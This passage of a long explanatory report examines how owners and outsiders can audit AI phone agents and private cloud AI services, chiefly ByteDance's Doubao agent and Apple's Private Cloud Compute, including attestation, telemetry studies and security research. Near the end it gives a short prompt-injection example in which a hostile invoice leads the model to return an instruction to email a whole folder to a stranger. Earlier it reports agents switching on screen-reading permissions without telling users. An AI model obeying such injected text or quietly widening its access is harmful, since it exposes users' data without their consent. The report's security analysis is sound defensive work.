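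Aura proposes such a record. A protected part of the operating system, the Agent Kernel, would save the user's instructions, the main agent's plans, the answers from each app's agent, and every sensitive operation. Each entry would include the digital identity of the agent responsible. The entries would stay in an encrypted database on the phone, and a settings page would summarise them in plain language. Users could delete entries, and nothing would go to the cloud without their permission.

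For disputes, the phone could export a signed fingerprint of the record. The paper suggests a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. For four entries *r*₁ to *r*₄, with *H* for the hash function and "‖" for joining two values, the final hash is:

*R* = *H*( *H*(*H*(*r*₁) ‖ *H*(*r*₂)) ‖ *H*(*H*(*r*₃) ‖ *H*(*r*₄)) )

Suppose *r*₃ records an order that the user disputes. The user can show the shop *r*₃, the hash of *r*₄, and the combined hash of *r*₁ and *r*₂. The shop can then recompute *R* and confirm that *r*₃ belongs to the signed record without seeing the other three entries.

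The signature would show that a genuine Agent Kernel produced the record, but not that the record is complete, because the user may have deleted entries before exporting it. The kernel would also come from the phone's maker, so an owner who distrusts the maker would need another source of evidence. Aura would block an app's agent from contacting servers that it hadn't registered in advance. This could stop an invoice agent from sending files to a stranger, but it wouldn't limit how much the agent sends to a registered server. The team measured task success, attacks and speed, but didn't test the audit record separately.

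### How apps and regulators responded

Within days of the launch, many of China's largest apps, including the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay, blocked the agent. WeChat, the country's main messaging app, logged some users out. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. ByteDance then restricted the agent in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). These restrictions reduce what the agent can see and do, but give users no record of what it saw earlier.

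The app companies also had commercial reasons to object, because people see fewer advertisements when an agent shops for them. But the companies' records were a real problem, because they named the user as the buyer even when the agent had placed the order. If agents had to identify themselves, as Zou and colleagues propose, the companies could log agents' orders correctly, but they could also block competitors' agents more easily.

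Some other phone agents use accessibility services, which Android provides for people who can't use a screen in the usual way. Researchers at the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, tested six phones with AI agents. Sacks reports that the agents switched on accessibility permissions and could read everything on the screen without notifying the user. Some phones turned the permission off after the task, but others left it on after ordering a taxi. Unlike a signature permission, this one appears in the phone's settings, so an owner who knows where to look can turn it off.

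Industry contacts told Sacks that Chinese regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene. China's Personal Information Protection Law already requires companies to explain how they use personal data, assess the risks of handling sensitive data, keep those assessments for at least three years, and conduct regular compliance audits. ByteDance lists the law among the main references for its whitepaper and describes an internal assessment process. But the law doesn't generally require companies to publish assessments or audits, and a phone's owner can't use them to find out what the agent did on a particular day.

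### What phones send without an agent

A phone also sends telemetry when no agent is running. Douglas Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, measured this in 2021 on a rooted Google Pixel 2 and a jailbroken iPhone 8 (one with Apple's restrictions removed). This access let him decrypt traffic that a normal owner couldn't read. He declined optional data sharing and recorded what the phones sent at first start-up, when he inserted a SIM card, and while they were idle.

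| | Pixel to Google | iPhone to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes after start-up | about 1 MB | about 42 KB |
| Every 12 hours when idle | about 1 MB | about 52 KB |

Both phones contacted their makers every four and a half minutes on average. The phones sent identifiers such as the serial number and, if a SIM card was inserted, the phone number. The iPhone could also send Apple the network addresses of nearby devices. Google disputed Leith's method and his conclusion that it collected about twenty times as much data as Apple.

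Later in 2021, Haoyu Liu, Paul Patras and Leith compared six versions of Android, four from phone makers (Samsung, Xiaomi, Huawei and Realme) and two independent (LineageOS and /e/OS). They again chose the most private settings and decrypted the traffic. All four makers' versions sent substantial amounts of data while idle, some of it to other companies with preinstalled apps, and the owner couldn't turn this off. Xiaomi's phone reported which app screens the user opened and for how long. /e/OS sent essentially nothing. LineageOS sent its own developers very little, but the researchers had installed Google's apps on it, and those sent data to Google. The comparison suggests that what a phone sends depends more on its preinstalled apps and services than on the open code all six systems share.

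The same group has published more since. In 2022 Leith found that Google's Messages app sent Google a hash of each message's text, and Google agreed to make changes. A 2023 study of phones sold in China found that preinstalled software from three popular brands sent out locations, phone numbers, app use and call histories without users' consent, even after the phone left the country. In 2025 Leith found that Google's software stored some cookies and identifiers on Android phones before the user had opened any Google app, without asking for consent.

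None of these studies covers a built-in agent, and the exact amounts from 2021 don't describe a phone on sale now, but they give a sense of scale. If the estimate for the Doubao agent is roughly right, it sends at least twenty times as much data in a single task as Leith's idle Pixel sent in twelve hours. Volume is a poor measure of harm, though, because a location or a phone number takes up only a few bytes.

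### GrapheneOS and Google's own agent

GrapheneOS is an open version of Android for a small range of phones, mainly Google's Pixels. It comes without Google's apps or a system-level agent. Owners can install Google's services as ordinary apps, without the special rights they have on most Android phones. Because the GrapheneOS developers control the system signature, an agent from another company can't obtain INJECT_EVENTS or silent screen capture. It has to ask the user for screen sharing or accessibility access. The user can also block any app's internet access, which would stop an agent with a remote model from working.

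An outsider can check more of GrapheneOS than of the Doubao phone. GrapheneOS's source is public, it supports reproducible builds, and its developers publish a list of the connections it makes by default. Its Auditor app uses the phone's security hardware to confirm that the phone is running a genuine copy of the system. But the phone's firmware is still closed, and GrapheneOS doesn't give owners root access, because that would weaken the protection between apps. GrapheneOS also can't help with what happens to a screenshot after an agent uploads it. If a user installs a closed agent and grants it accessibility access, the agent may read text in windows that FLAG_SECURE keeps out of screenshots.

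Google has taken a more restricted approach than ByteDance. In February 2026 it announced that Gemini, its AI assistant, would begin operating apps on the Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26. The trial covered a few food delivery, grocery and taxi apps in the United States and South Korea. Gemini opens the app in a separate virtual window, where the user can watch, take over or stop it. Google says Gemini asks before completing sensitive steps such as a purchase. Users who watch the window see more of what Gemini does than they would from a final summary.

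Gemini is also a closed client that sends screenshots to remote servers. The news site 9to5Google found a warning in a test version of Google's app that human reviewers might see the screenshots if the user had activity history switched on. The text also advised against using the feature for tasks involving sensitive information. Google has a separate cloud service with attestation, but doesn't appear to have said that this feature uses it.

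Google is also developing AppFunctions, which lets an app offer named actions to an agent so that the agent doesn't have to read the screen. A request to "order item 17" contains less unrelated data than a screenshot, and it is easier to log and understand than a tap at screen coordinates. AppFunctions works only if app developers choose to offer these actions, and ByteDance found in December 2025 that some developers can be reluctant.

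Android's existing records don't give owners a full account of what an agent reads and does. The privacy dashboard shows which apps recently used the camera, microphone or location, but not which ones read the screen. In May 2025 Google announced Intrusion Logging, which stores encrypted logs of a phone's activity in the cloud so that only the owner can read them and malware on the phone can't erase them. Google designed it for people who suspect their phone has spyware, and its announcement didn't mention agents. A similar log of every screen an agent read and every button it pressed would give owners much of what Zou and colleagues propose.

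## Apple: closed devices and a cloud that proves which software it runs

Apple publishes the source of some parts of iOS and macOS, but outsiders can't build either system from it, and an iPhone runs only versions that Apple has signed. Owners depend largely on the records Apple provides to know what an agent does there. Apple has been more open about its servers. Since 2024 its devices have sent harder AI requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), whose servers must identify their software before a device sends them any of the user's data. ByteDance had only promised something similar for the Doubao agent.

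### What an owner can see on the device

On a Mac, an agent can have system-level access if the owner grants it. A program needs the user's permission to open the Documents, Desktop or Downloads folder, record the screen or control other applications. System Settings lists the programs that have each permission. A broader permission, Full Disk Access, covers nearly all of the user's files, including stored mail and messages.

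The list can mislead people who use coding agents. If someone starts Claude Code in Terminal, macOS treats Terminal as the responsible program, so the list shows Terminal, and the agent inherits Terminal's permissions. An owner who once gave Terminal Full Disk Access to run a backup has also given it to every agent they start there.

An iPhone app can normally reach only its own data and what the user shares with it, and it can't tap another app's buttons. ByteDance therefore couldn't offer an agent like Doubao on an iPhone without Apple's cooperation. Siri, Apple's assistant, can act in other apps through named actions that their developers provide, which are similar to Google's AppFunctions.

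iPhones and iPads have an App Privacy Report, which the owner has to switch on. It covers the last seven days and shows when each app used things like the location, camera, microphone or contacts, and which internet domains it contacted. An owner might notice that an invoice app had contacted an advertising company, but couldn't see what it had sent.

The Apple Intelligence Report covers Apple's built-in AI features. The owner chooses whether it goes back 15 minutes or seven days, then exports it as a text file. The file includes prompts and answers, whether the model ran on the device or in PCC, and the PCC servers' statements of which software they were running. This is an unusually full record for an ordinary owner, but the default is 15 minutes, so many people who look for yesterday's request won't find it. Apple's own software writes the report, so, as with Microsoft's Diagnostic Data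 Viewer, an owner who distrusts the company needs a second source.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | Any owner | What each program may reach |
| App Privacy Report | Any iPhone or iPad owner | Use of sensors and personal data, domains contacted |
| Apple Intelligence Report | Any owner of a device with these features | AI requests and answers, with server identities |
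| eslogger | A Mac administrator | New processes and file activity |
| Endpoint Security programs | Developers whom Apple approves | The same events, and the ability to block some actions |
| Debuggers on Apple's own services | Owners of a Mac with system protection off, or of a research iPhone | Data inside Apple's programs before encryption |

The fourth tool, eslogger, comes with macOS and is the nearest equivalent to the Linux audit subsystem. A developer who wants to write a better monitor needs an entitlement, a right that Apple signs into a program and that the system requires for certain operations. System Integrity Protection normally prevents even an administrator from attaching a debugger to Apple's own programs. Mac owners can turn this protection off, but that makes the Mac considerably less secure. Because iPhone owners can't turn it off, Apple lends special iPhones to researchers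 whose applications it accepts.

The device encrypts each request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC) before sending it, so that only particular servers can decrypt it. A proxy run by the device's owner would therefore record the request's size and timing but not its text.

### Why the server has to read the request

A messaging service can pass on encrypted text without reading it, but a model has to read an invoice to summarise it. In principle, homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on encrypted data. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, concluded that this doesn't yet scale to large language models, so Apple's servers need the unencrypted text. The firm called Apple's design exceptional and said it went beyond most other cloud AI services of the time.

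Apple's June 2024 design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets out rules for its servers. They may use the data they receive only to answer the user's request, must delete it afterwards, and must not let anyone else see it, including Apple staff. Outsiders must also be able to check that the servers follow these rules.

### How a request reaches the server

Suppose a user selects the text of an invoice on a Mac and chooses "Summarize". The request passes through five stages.

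**Anonymous tokens.** Apple has to know that a request comes from a genuine device, but doesn't need to know whose it is. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of token used for this. The device first identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived token. It then uses that token to collect a batch of one-time tokens, and attaches one to each request.

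Apple signs the tokens without seeing them, using a blind signature. In Cloudflare's explanation of the similar Privacy Pass scheme, the signer is asked to sign "a masked version of the token". In the simplest form of blind signature, the signer has two public numbers, *n* and *e*, and a secret one, *d*. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time, gives back the original number.

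1. The device picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends *b* = *m* · *r*ᵉ mod *n*.
2. The signer returns *b*ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r* mod *n*.
3. The device divides by *r* and keeps the signature *s* = *m*ᵈ mod *n*.

Anyone can confirm the signature by checking that *s*ᵉ mod *n* equals *m*.

For example, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The device picks *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, computes 5 · 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The signer returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The device divides this by 2 to get the signature 14, which is valid because 14³ mod 33 = 5. When the device later presents the token 5 with the signature 14, the signer can't link them to the 7 and 28 from the signing step, because a suitable *r* exists for every possible token. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and hash the token first.

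The device's internet address could still identify the user, so the request first goes to a relay run by another company. The relay sees the address but can't decrypt the request, and Apple receives the request without the address. Dittmar and colleagues point out that this protection fails if the two companies exchange addresses.

Before sending the invoice, the device checks what software the server is running, a step called attestation. When a PCC server starts, its hardware computes hashes of the code it loads. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, holds a private key that nobody can copy out of it. The server produces a signed statement containing the hashes and the matching public key, and the device checks the signature against a certificate that Apple issued for that particular machine. A server that loaded altered software would have to report different hashes.

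The device then checks that those hashes belong to a release in Apple's public transparency log. If they don't, the device refuses to use the server.

The device encrypts the invoice with a new key, then encrypts that key for a small group of servers that passed both checks. Apple's load balancer proposes the group, but it doesn't know which user sent the request, so it can't easily steer one person's invoices to a compromised server. An attacker who controlled a single server could read only a small share of all requests.

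The chosen server decrypts the invoice, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. According to Apple's post, the servers have no remote command line or general-purpose logging, and the only log entries they can send out are of types specified in advance. Each restart replaces the encryption keys for the data disk, which makes anything left on it unreadable.

All of this depends on the device's own software carrying out the checks. Apple writes that software too, so a changed version of iOS could skip them.

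### How the log limits Apple

Apple's log is append-only, so Apple can add releases but can't remove or alter one without detection. Such logs generally use a Merkle tree, like the one in the Tsinghua researchers' design for a phone agent's records, and the operator signs the final hash, called the root. To show that a release is in a log of 1,024 entries, the operator needs to supply only ten other hashes (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the device can then recompute the root.

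A second kind of proof shows that today's root contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to a chosen victim. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the roots that different people receive. Apple's research tools include a check of the log's consistency.

Apple could still release harmful software, but it would have to leave a permanent hash of that software in the log, which an investigator could later use as evidence. Apple promises to publish the matching program files within 90 days of logging a release, or when the relevant software updates come out, if that is sooner. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple couldn't then publish a harmless version in its place, because its hash wouldn't match the one in the log.

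### What Apple publishes and what it withholds

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, opened most of the research material to everyone. It includes:

- the program files of every production release
- a detailed security guide
- the source code of selected parts, under a licence that limits its use
- a virtual research environment, in which a researcher can run the server software on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory

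Apple has published source code for creating and checking attestations, for the client on the user's device and for the filter for log entries. In the virtual environment, a researcher can send requests to a demonstration model, attach a debugger and modify the software. Apple adapts the kernel and the start-up process for this environment, so it doesn't exactly match a production server.

Apple withholds the rest of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues add that the program files lack symbols, the names that help analysts follow compiled code. They also say the builds aren't reproducible, so researchers can't confirm that the programs were built from the published source.

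Apple also commissions outside audits and publishes a new report every quarter. Apple says the auditor examines how the company prepares, verifies and protects the servers. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services, so the reports don't show whether the software deletes an invoice.

The bounty programme has produced more direct evidence. In 2024 Apple offered between $50,000 and $1 million for different classes of attack on PCC. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Drinor Selmanaj, a security company founder, received $150,000 for finding an error in a check that a server performs at start-up. The error let him write files with the highest system rights and then divert data connected with AI requests to his own machine. Someone outside Apple could find this serious fault, which is far less likely on an ordinary closed service. But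 any server running the faulty release would have passed attestation, because the fault was in software Apple had approved.

### What researchers found on the client

Dittmar and colleagues, at the University of Potsdam and the Technical University of Darmstadt, examined the device side of PCC. They used a Mac mini with System Integrity Protection switched off and confirmed the main results on a research iPhone. They asked the Notes application to summarise text, recorded the messages between Apple's background programs, and changed the stored tokens to see how the service responded.

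The devices used the PCC protocol. Apple's software sends a request to PCC only if the local model can't handle it. On macOS 15.4, proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran on the Mac, while summaries, lists, tables and suggested email replies used PCC.

This decision happens in the background, and the user gets no notice before a request leaves the device. There is also no setting that allows only local models. These two limits affect users most, because someone summarizing a confidential contract can't restrict the work to the Mac and can learn where the text went only afterwards, from the Apple Intelligence Report. To be sure the text stays on the Mac, they have to avoid the feature or turn it off.

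The paper overstates how much email goes to PCC servers. It says that once a user enables Apple's AI features, all their emails go to a PCC server for summaries, but its own table lists the Mail application's automatic summaries as local. The table lists only suggested replies and summaries that the user requests as using PCC.

The experiments with tokens turned up several differences between Apple's description and the service:

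- **Reusable one-time tokens.** The researchers restored a used token from a backup and could use it between two and five times before the service rejected it. This hardly affects privacy, because an ordinary device doesn't reuse its tokens. If one did, Apple's gateway could tell that those few requests came from the same device. The flaw mainly weakens Apple's control over how much people use the service.
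- **A signature check that appears to be off.** The researchers overwrote the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, and the server still answered. The published source contains a check that should have failed. An attacker would still need a valid one-time token, so this exposes nobody's invoice. It could let people evade the abuse controls that Apple may add later.
- **Tokens from different devices.** The service accepted a long-lived token from one Mac with one-time tokens from another, although Apple's documentation says it verifies that they belong together. This too concerns access to the service more than the contents of requests.
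- **Linkable tokens.** Each one-time token comes with a random value that can prove which long-lived token it came from. Only the server that processes the request receives everything needed to make the connection. A dishonest server could tell that several requests came from one device, but the blind signature would still hide whose device it was, unless the text gave it away.

The inactive check has little effect on privacy but matters to an auditor, because someone who read Apple's source would have concluded that the server verifies the signature. Only an experiment on the live service revealed that it apparently doesn't. The cause is unknown, but one possibility is a setting that Apple can change without a new release. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services whose configuration can change while a server is running, according to the chapter list that ConductAtlas saved. A reviewer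 would need to know those settings as well as the program.

The team also ran thousands of benchmark questions through PCC between December 2025 and March 2026 and found no sign that earlier requests influenced later answers. This is consistent with Apple's promise to delete requests, but a server could store them without using them in later answers.

Dittmar and colleagues reported the flaws to Apple before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks. At the time of the study, outside developers could send their own requests to PCC only by disabling the Mac's protections. But in June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that developers could use a PCC model in their apps through an official programming framework, which should make ordinary black-box tests easier.

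### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple hardware in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced that new AI features would also run on Google Cloud, with models that Apple built using the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple uses these servers for the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use", in which the model chooses actions for the device or an app to carry out. This part of PCC is therefore the most relevant to someone checking an agent.

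The new servers combine hardware from three companies. Intel's processors use a feature called TDX to encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the rest of the server can't read it. NVIDIA's graphics processors, which run the model, have a comparable protection. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes Google's Titan security chip as the anchor of the arrangement.

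Apple doesn't rely on these features alone. It says that everything from the firmware to the application has to meet the same transparency rules, and that its devices will accept only software that Apple has approved. It also added two safeguards against tampered hardware:

- A public ledger, append-only like the software log, lists every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. A server that isn't on the list shouldn't be able to join, even if its processor is genuine.
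- For components that could leak user data if someone compromised them, the attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware whose key starts the chain of signatures. If an attacker extracted a key from an Intel processor, they would still need a valid signature from another company's hardware.

The second rule matters because Google runs the data centres and makes the Titan chip. If the other root belongs to Intel or NVIDIA, Google can't vouch for a false server on its own. Apple's announcement doesn't list which two roots cover each component, which an auditor would need to know to test the rule.

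Such rules address a real danger. In 2025 university researchers published several attacks in which someone with physical access to a server inserted a cheap device between the processor and its memory. In some cases, including on Intel processors with TDX, they recovered the keys that sign attestations, so they could forge an attestation from an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD replied that their protections weren't meant to stop this kind of physical attack. NVIDIA pointed to physical security in data centres as an additional defence.

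Apple, by contrast, includes physical attackers in the threats that PCC must withstand. For its own servers, it photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each machine with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. For Google's servers, the ledger and the second root of trust should stop a forged server outside the fleet. A patient data-centre insider who has access to a listed machine is harder to rule out, but the random choice of servers limits which users' data that person could reach.

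### What had arrived by late 2026

Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards the full set of protections during the summer preview. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported in June that the system wasn't fully implemented. Ivan Krstić, who leads Apple's security engineering, gave more technical detail at a conference that month, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

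| Part | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Program files, log and virtual environment for PCC on Apple hardware | Public since 2024 |
| PCC models for outside developers | Announced in June 2026 |
| Full protections on Google Cloud | Promised during the summer preview, no public confirmation of completion |
| Program files for Google Cloud | Promised in June 2026, no clear record of publication |
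| Access to live servers in a research mode | Promised through the bounty programme |
| Updated security guide and research programme for Google Cloud | Promised for later in 2026 |

As of 18 August, Apple had not posted anything newer about PCC on its security research site. It may have finished some of this work in the autumn without announcing it prominently, but nobody outside the companies involved appears to have published a test of the Google Cloud servers. The most recent audit period on Apple's list ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the expansion. Until a newer audit or an independent test appears, the evidence for the claims about Google Cloud is mainly statements from the companies that built it.

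### A genuine program can still misbehave

Attestation identifies a program, but the user wants to know whether that program keeps the invoice. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, examine the gap between the two. They write *m*(*B*) for the fingerprint of a server program *B*, and *L* for the log of approved releases. The device accepts the server if:

- the attestation of *m*(*B*) is valid, and
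- *m*(*B*) is in *L*

Neither condition covers what *B* does with the data. People infer *B*'s behaviour from its identity, because they trust its maker or somebody has examined the program. Husain and Nguyen credit this distinction between identity and behaviour to a 2004 paper on attestation by Haldar, Chandra and Franz.

Apple introduced Apple Reference Image in September 2026 to prove that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw picture to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which verifies the camera's signature and produces the finished image. PCC has to decrypt the picture to do this, so the approved program running there could in principle extract information from it.

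To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built a small imitation of PCC on their own computers with two server programs, both listed in the approved log. Both programs resized a photograph and sent it back. The second also calculated and saved a gradient, a set of numbers that indicates how to adjust a model during training. The client accepted both programs for all 27 test photographs, and the images they returned were byte-for-byte identical. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, which showed that the checks were working.

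The saved numbers were in effect a copy of a small version of the photograph. For the type of network they used, the gradient for one artificial neuron's weights equals the picture *x* multiplied by a single number, the gradient *g* for that neuron's bias:

*w* = *g* · *x*, so *x* = *w* ÷ *g*

If two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.7 and *g* is 0.5, the program saves 0.1 and 0.35 along with the 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 recovers both pixels. The researchers reconstructed every 64 × 64 picture almost perfectly this way. Each gradient took up about 48 KB, as expected for 64 × 64 pixels with three colours and four bytes per value. The extra work added no more than 57 milliseconds to any request, even for a 94 MB photograph, so a user probably wouldn't notice it.

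The experiment is less alarming than it may sound. Husain and Nguyen say they have no evidence that Apple trains on these photographs. They added the dishonest program to the log themselves, so it was certain to be accepted, and they let it write to an ordinary disk. In PCC, a program would have to get the data past controls that limit what can leave the server, and do so before the next restart made the disk unreadable. Most networks also reveal their input less exactly than the one in the experiment.

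Apple would also have to publish the dishonest program. The fingerprints of the two programs differed, so a researcher could compare the releases and look for the code that saves the gradient. This is the best answer to Husain and Nguyen's objection, and it is why attestation is much more valuable when the software is published. But somebody has to do the analysis, and the xz backdoor got past people who had far more source code to read than Apple provides. Husain and Nguyen add that a reviewer has to examine the settings and the model too, since a model's weights can produce behaviour that isn't visible in ordinary code.

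They recommend that Apple forbid the photo program from computing or keeping anything it doesn't need, give it only temporary memory, block any outgoing connections that an outside reviewer hasn't approved, and document exactly what leaves PCC. These rules would make the reviewer's job easier, because confirming that a program can't store or send data is simpler than understanding everything it computes.

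Mathematical proofs can go further and show what small pieces of code do. In May 2026 Apple published proofs that two of its new encryption routines match their official specifications. Nobody has a comparable proof for a whole AI server, and Apple hasn't claimed one.

Attestation protects the data from the server's operator but has no bearing on whether the model's output is safe to act on. If an invoice contains a prompt injection, an attested PCC server may run exactly the published software, delete everything afterwards and still return an instruction to email the whole folder to a stranger.

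### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It extends the AI features of phones with Gemini models that run on Google's own chips. Like Apple's system, it is designed to keep users' data from the company's staff, and it uses attestation, encryption between its components and a relay that hides the user's IP address.

Outsiders could check much less of Google's system at launch. Google relied on an external auditor for the first release and planned further transparency and attestation later, to allow "deeper independent verifiability over time". The auditor, the security firm NCC Group (2025), spent at least 85 person-days reviewing the architecture, the encryption, the relay and the system's log. This was a substantial review, and the auditors had access that ordinary researchers did not. But it covered only selected components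 at one time, whereas anyone with a suitable Mac can examine each new release of PCC for Apple's hardware.

*OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open design for a similar service on standard server hardware. It starts from the problem that a provider who controls both hardware and software can normally read every request. An openly published design could let outsiders compare the running program with its full source. They cannot do this with Apple's service because Apple withholds code and its builds cannot be reproduced.

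Google now plans to let Private AI Compute store memories, which would give assistants continuity across a person's devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). An agent that remembers which supplier sent which invoice would be more useful, but Google would have to change what it promises users. If a server keeps nothing, auditors only have to check that it deletes each request. With a permanent memory, they would also have to check who holds the keys to it, which programs can open it, and whether entries that users delete are really gone.
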